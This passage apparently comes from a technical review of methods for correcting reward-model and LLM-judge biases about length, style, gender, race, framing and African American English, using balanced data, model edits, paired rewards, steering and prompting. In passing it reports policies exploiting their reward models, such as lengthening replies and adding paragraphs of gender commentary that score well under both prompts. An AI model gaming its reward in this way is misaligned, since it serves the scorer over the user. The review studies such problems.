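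which is lowest when w is zero. If q is 1, lowering w from 0 to −1 cuts the one-sided loss from 0.31 to 0.13 but raises the balanced loss from 0.31 to 0.41.

They had good reason to work on the data, because the models' shared preferences probably came from the Reddit forums used for preference training. Before that training, the base models disagreed about the markers. For example, Flan-T5 strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon preferred the reverse. After it, all the models favoured "woman" and "black".

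The reward model trained on the expanded data was about as accurate as before, and markers changed its accuracy much less. Its preference between "I am a woman" and "I am a man" nearly disappeared. Training with race markers also reduced the effect of gender markers, though less than training with gender markers did. However, the model now clearly preferred replies with no marker. The balanced loss does not explain this preference. Kumar and colleagues take it as a sign that the model had learned to recognise irrelevant text. The preference does no harm in a chatbot, which has no gender to state.

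The method assumes that a marker never changes which reply is better. That assumption is reasonable for gender on a legal advice forum, but it would be wrong for "I am an emergency dispatcher" in a discussion of police response times.

### Finding the biases first

Both methods require developers to know which wording to correct. *RewardExplainer* (He et al.) instead trained an LLM to propose traits that might explain why a reward model scored one reply above another. A trait counted as confirmed if adding it to the lower-scoring reply raised that reply's score and removing it from the higher-scoring reply lowered that one's. After training, 38% to 48% of the LLM's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

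The researchers applied this to 50 pairs of replies scored by a reward model based on Mistral 7B and identified six traits that seemed unrelated to quality. One was a "polished prestige style", which turns "You can expect around 70% accuracy" into "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". This is close to the difference between plain and academic register. The others included padding, repeating the user's situation back to them, and decisive wording.

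He and colleagues then had GPT-4o add these traits to rejected replies and trained three reward models on the results. They also trained a control version of each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

| Test | Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench, all items | FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
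| | Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| | Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| RewardHackBench, style items | FsfairX | 74.6% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| | Mistral | 72.0% | 75.7% | 75.1% |
| | Skywork | 80.3% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| | Mistral | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| | Skywork | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

Ordinary data alone, the control, produced at least 60% of each model's improvement on RewardHackBench as a whole. On the items classed as style, targeted data never did better than ordinary data. Targeting helped most on JudgeBiasBench, where two of the models gained 4 to 5 points more than their controls. On JudgeBench, a test of general judging ability, the Mistral model lost 1.3 points and the Skywork model 0.4, while FsfairX gained 1.7. The results are not broken down by trait, so they don't show whether the polished style lost its advantage.

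### Editing a finished reward model

Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. In the last step of most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the model's internal state:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the internal state at the end of the reply, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. If a direction in h carries information about length, removing that direction removes its influence on the score.

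Fein and colleagues found such directions by comparing averages. For hedging, they took the average state for answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge, and scaled the result to length 1. With p for this direction, the corrected state is

h′ = h − (p · h) p

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the weights instead:

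w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

C is the direction in which the internal state varies with the attribute, and λ sets the strength of the edit. If λ is 1 and C points the same way as p, the two formulas give the same scores. The methods differ in how they find the direction, how far they move the internal state along it and how they select the attributes to correct.

Fein and colleagues' length edit cut the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older DeBERTa model. After their hedging edit, the models tended to prefer the plain version of an answer when they could identify the correct answer and the hedged version when they could not, which is more useful than indifference to doubt. Removing the general penalty for hedging seems to have let the models' knowledge influence their scores more.

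With all the edits combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised accuracy only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Some directions also carry information that a reward model needs. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer, and measured the correlation between the level a model preferred and whether it could identify that answer as the correct one. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged. No setting solved the problem for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users' wrong guesses also reduced agreement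 with their correct ones.

Liu and colleagues choose the strength λ separately for each attribute, taking the value that changes scores the most while keeping any loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a fixed limit. For each new set of replies, their method ranks seven attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the highest-ranked edit or several edits together. The ranking requires a sample of replies but no labels. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models.

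| Test | Before | Retraining | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The largest gain was 18 points on Arena-StyleConflict, a test in which style conflicts with people's choices. Before the edit, style led the models to the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Afterwards, they were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing, and three of the five were still below 50%. Reducing the influence of wording does not by itself make a reward model better at judging content.

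The edits improved the policies trained with the reward models. Training Qwen3 4B with the original Mistral reward model lengthened its average reply from 274 words to 331, while training with the edited one lengthened it only to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the shorter replies higher in quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). A Llama policy also gave shorter replies when trained with the edited reward model, with no difference in quality. These ratings come from an LLM judge, which may itself be biased by length.

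A weakness of this approach is that it selects attributes by their influence, whether or not that influence is deserved. If a set of prompts asked for formal letters, a reward model would be right to respond strongly to formality. An edit for formality, which is not among the seven attributes, would then rank highly and remove a preference the model should keep.

### Comparing answers during policy training

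If the training algorithm corrects for a reward model's bias, the policy may not learn all of it. Demir and colleagues tested several such corrections for the gender and race bonuses described earlier. Let x and x′ be two prompts that differ only in the person's gender, let y and y′ be the policy's answers to them, and let τ be a set of rules that swaps the gendered words in an answer.

The simplest of their reward-based methods, reward symmetrisation, scores every answer under both prompts and takes the average:

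paired reward = ½ [ r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y)) ]

Averaging an answer's scores under the two prompts reduces the advantage of an answer that scores well only under its own prompt. But the average does not show how far apart the two scores are, so an answer that scores 3.0 and 1.0 still ranks above one that scores 1.9 under both. In the experiment, this method reduced stereotypes, but the policy began to add whole paragraphs of commentary about gender or race. Demir and colleagues suspect that such commentary scores well under both prompts.

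Reward expectation matching goes after the gap itself. With μ for the average score of answers to x and μ′ for the average score of answers to x′, it adds the penalty

loss = ½ (μ − μ′)²

To apply this to individual answers, the researchers adjust each answer's usual GRPO reward:

adjusted reward = usual reward − α × (average for this prompt − average for the other prompt) × (this answer's score − average for this prompt)

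They set α to 0.1. If answers about the man score higher on average, the best of them lose some reward and the best answers about the woman gain some.

The method is flawed because μ and μ′ come from different prompts, whose scores may not share a scale. Demir and colleagues' reward model scores answers about 0.23 points higher when the prompt describes a man. Suppose a policy gives a woman and a man the same answers, which score 2.00 under her prompt and 2.23 under his. The method would treat this difference as unfairness and push the policy to give the man worse answers, or the woman better ones, until the scores matched, creating a difference in treatment where there had been none.

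The transformed version compares both sets of answers under each prompt in turn:

loss = ½ ( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )² + ½ ( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )²

In the example, it compares 2.00 with 2.00 and 2.23 with 2.23, so it makes no correction. A gap now appears only if the policy writes different kinds of answers for the two people.

Another method penalised any difference between the policy's word-by-word predictions under the two prompts, without using rewards. It did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much worse on open-ended answers, where the two texts started out similar and then diverged.

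All the methods scored about the same as ordinary training on prompts that mentioned no people, so they reduced general quality little. The LLM judges rated the transformed version best for equal treatment. But none of the methods kept the policy as even-handed as it had been at the start. Even with the transformed version, answers written for the group in the prompt scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than answers written for the other group with the words swapped. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, answers with leads of that size would win 60% to 73% of comparisons.

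Applying the method to dialect would require a τ that translates between AAE and SAE. A few reliable rules can swap "he" and "she", but dialect translation can change "that request" into "no request", as it did in *Rejected Dialects*. Such errors would become part of the training signal.

### Steering a model towards AAE

The only one of these remedies with a test on dialect changes a language model's internal activity while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 7,000 pairs of tweets to find, in each layer of a model, the average difference between its activity after an AAE opening and after the SAE version. The researchers then looked for the layers that mattered most. They disrupted the AAE features in an opening, restored the normal activity in one layer at a time, and measured how far this moved the model towards the AAE continuation. They added the AAE direction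 to the four layers with the largest effect:

new activity = old activity + β × (layer's share of the effect) × (AAE direction)

Before steering, the six models chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening 30% to 44% of the time. Steering raised this by 18 to 24 points in every model, to 50–66%. Fine-tuning on dialect-matched text raised it by only 6 to 12 points. Choices after SAE openings changed by less than 3 points, and accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points. The main side effect was in Phi-3, which became 19% worse at predicting SAE text, as measured by perplexity.

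Three native speakers of AAE also compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered text more natural in 63% of cases and the unsteered text more natural in 11%. They also called the steered text exaggerated less often (5% against 35%), so steering did not simply add more dialect features.

The exact figures may not be reliable. Gemma 3 chose AAE after an AAE opening 63.4% of the time in the study's main test, but only 42.9% of the time in this one before any steering. The two tests used different tweets, but this one had 2,000 pairs, so random sampling would not explain a 20-point gap.

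Steering might also help LLM judges, since choosing between continuations resembles their work, but it aims to match the user's dialect rather than to equalize scores. After steering, Mistral chose AAE 50.1% of the time. This was the lowest match among the six models, yet by the invariance criterion Mistral treated the two continuations almost equally. A developer has to decide whether the goal is matching the user's dialect or treating dialects equally before choosing the steering strength.

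### Prompting a model to consider another framing

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses only prompts. The model answers a question, rewrites the question in the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. This takes four calls to the model per question instead of one. The idea resembles the finding that people often stop showing framing effects once they have seen both frames.

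On BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias, the method reduced the average bias score of eight LLMs by 93% and the difference in bias between positive and negative framings by 92%. The scenarios used here leave out the information needed to answer, so "unknown" is always correct. A model that became cautious about everything would therefore get a perfect score.

Much of the gain also came from asking for a revision. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about disability, revision alone cut the bias score from 7.0 to 1.5, and the full method cut it to 0.2. On questions about gender, the gap between framings fell much less, from 3.9 to 2.5. On open-ended prompts that contained stereotypes, the gap in harmful responses fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

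Lim and colleagues' framings sometimes differ in content. One of their examples pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", but a person could consistently believe one without the other. Lim and colleagues also tested answers to questions rather than judgements of text. Showing an LLM judge two versions could even backfire, as it did when Kondapally and colleagues showed models AAE and SAE tweets side by side.

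### Rewriting a text before judging it

Another possible remedy is to rewrite every text in the same register, or reduce it to a list of claims, and have the judge score only the result. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects to translating users' AAE into Standard American English before a model answers, because this erases the dialect. That objection is weaker when only the judge sees the translation and the author's text is unchanged.

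Accuracy is the bigger problem. Lai's experiment with entertainment news was in effect a small trial of this remedy. The sober rewrites lost content and made none of the judges more accurate. LLM rewriters can also shift a text's politics, so a judge might score views the rewriter introduced along with the author's.

Extracting claims would remove more of the wording, but it would also remove qualities that a judge of helpfulness should notice, such as a clear order. The extraction program would also have to interpret contested terms. In the police example, it would have to decide whether "inequity" is a separate claim about unfairness or just a name for slow service. None of the remedies described above includes either step, so their results don't show how well either would work.

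### What the trials covered

| Remedy | What it changes | Wording tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Preference data | Length, lists, jargon, vagueness, sycophancy |
| Kumar and colleagues | Preference data | Gender and race markers in replies |
| He and colleagues | Preference data | Padding, polished style, decisive wording and three other traits |
| Fein and colleagues | Reward model | Length, hedging, order of options, sycophancy |
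| Liu and colleagues | Reward model | Length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy, emoji |
| Demir and colleagues | Policy training | Gender and race in prompts |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Running model | AAE |
| Lim and colleagues | Running model | Positive and negative framings of stereotypes |

Of the eight methods, only steering has been tested on dialect, and that test used language models rather than reward models. None has been tested on contested political terms.

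The results for tone are a poor guide to dialect. A hedge is a short phrase with one main effect, and a single direction in the internal state captures it well, whereas AAE is a system of grammar and vocabulary. A model can identify AAE almost perfectly from its internal activity, which suggests that a direction for it would be easy to find. But that direction might also carry information about subject matter or informality, as the confidence directions carried information about correctness. Balanced training data might be easier to control. A developer could add pairs in which each reply is randomly assigned to AAE or SAE, and have AAE speakers check the translations.

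### When equal scores are the wrong aim

All these methods assume that someone has correctly identified which differences in wording should not matter, and that assumption can be wrong for jargon. Even for everyday questions, people preferred the reply with jargon about a fifth of the time, and a cardiologist might prefer it more often. A reward model trained on pairs in which the reply with jargon always loses would mark down a good answer to a specialist. Similarly, some newer reward models trained to resist padding already penalise long correct solutions.

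With contested terms, the choice of training pairs matters more than the method, because balanced data can remove any preference, including one for accurate wording. If a developer trained a reward model on balanced pairs that swapped "unprovoked invasion" and "special military operation", the model would learn to give no credit for the more accurate description. The same training would be safer for "estate tax" and "death tax", which refer to the same tax and differ mainly in tone.

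Demir and colleagues dealt with this by sorting their prompt pairs before training by whether both prompts call for the same answer. The LLM sorting them could label a pair as needing different answers only if it named the content that should differ. When the researchers trained on a mixture of both kinds and applied their methods only to pairs that call for the same answer, answers to the other pairs did not get worse. So a developer can enforce equal treatment only on the pairs that call for it.

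Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting involves value judgements. They plan to release the prompt pairs but not the rubrics or the divisions of the data, to avoid presenting their choices as the truth. Agreeing on how to sort political terms would be even harder, because opponents often disagree about whether a term is a neutral name or a disputed claim.

A reward model that gave every reply the same score would meet the invariance criterion perfectly but would be useless. Similarly, Demir and colleagues' starting policy was even-handed but not very helpful. Any test of a remedy therefore needs to measure whether the model still scores good answers above bad ones, preferably when the good answer is in the disfavoured wording.

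Scoring replies in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) equally may not give users what they want either. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found corrections of their AAE hurtful and wanted to choose when an LLM uses the dialect. But Finch and colleagues' raters mostly preferred a chatbot that wrote in SAE. Equal scores would not specifically serve either preference. With no bonus for either dialect, training would leave the policy's habits unchanged, and chatbots already write almost entirely in SAE.

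A model can offer AAE to users who want it only if the reward depends on the request, which the invariance criterion allows. But users who write in AAE do not necessarily want replies in AAE, and a reward model that favored AAE replies to all of them would impose the dialect on those who prefer SAE. An explicit instruction or a setting would be better evidence of what the user wants.
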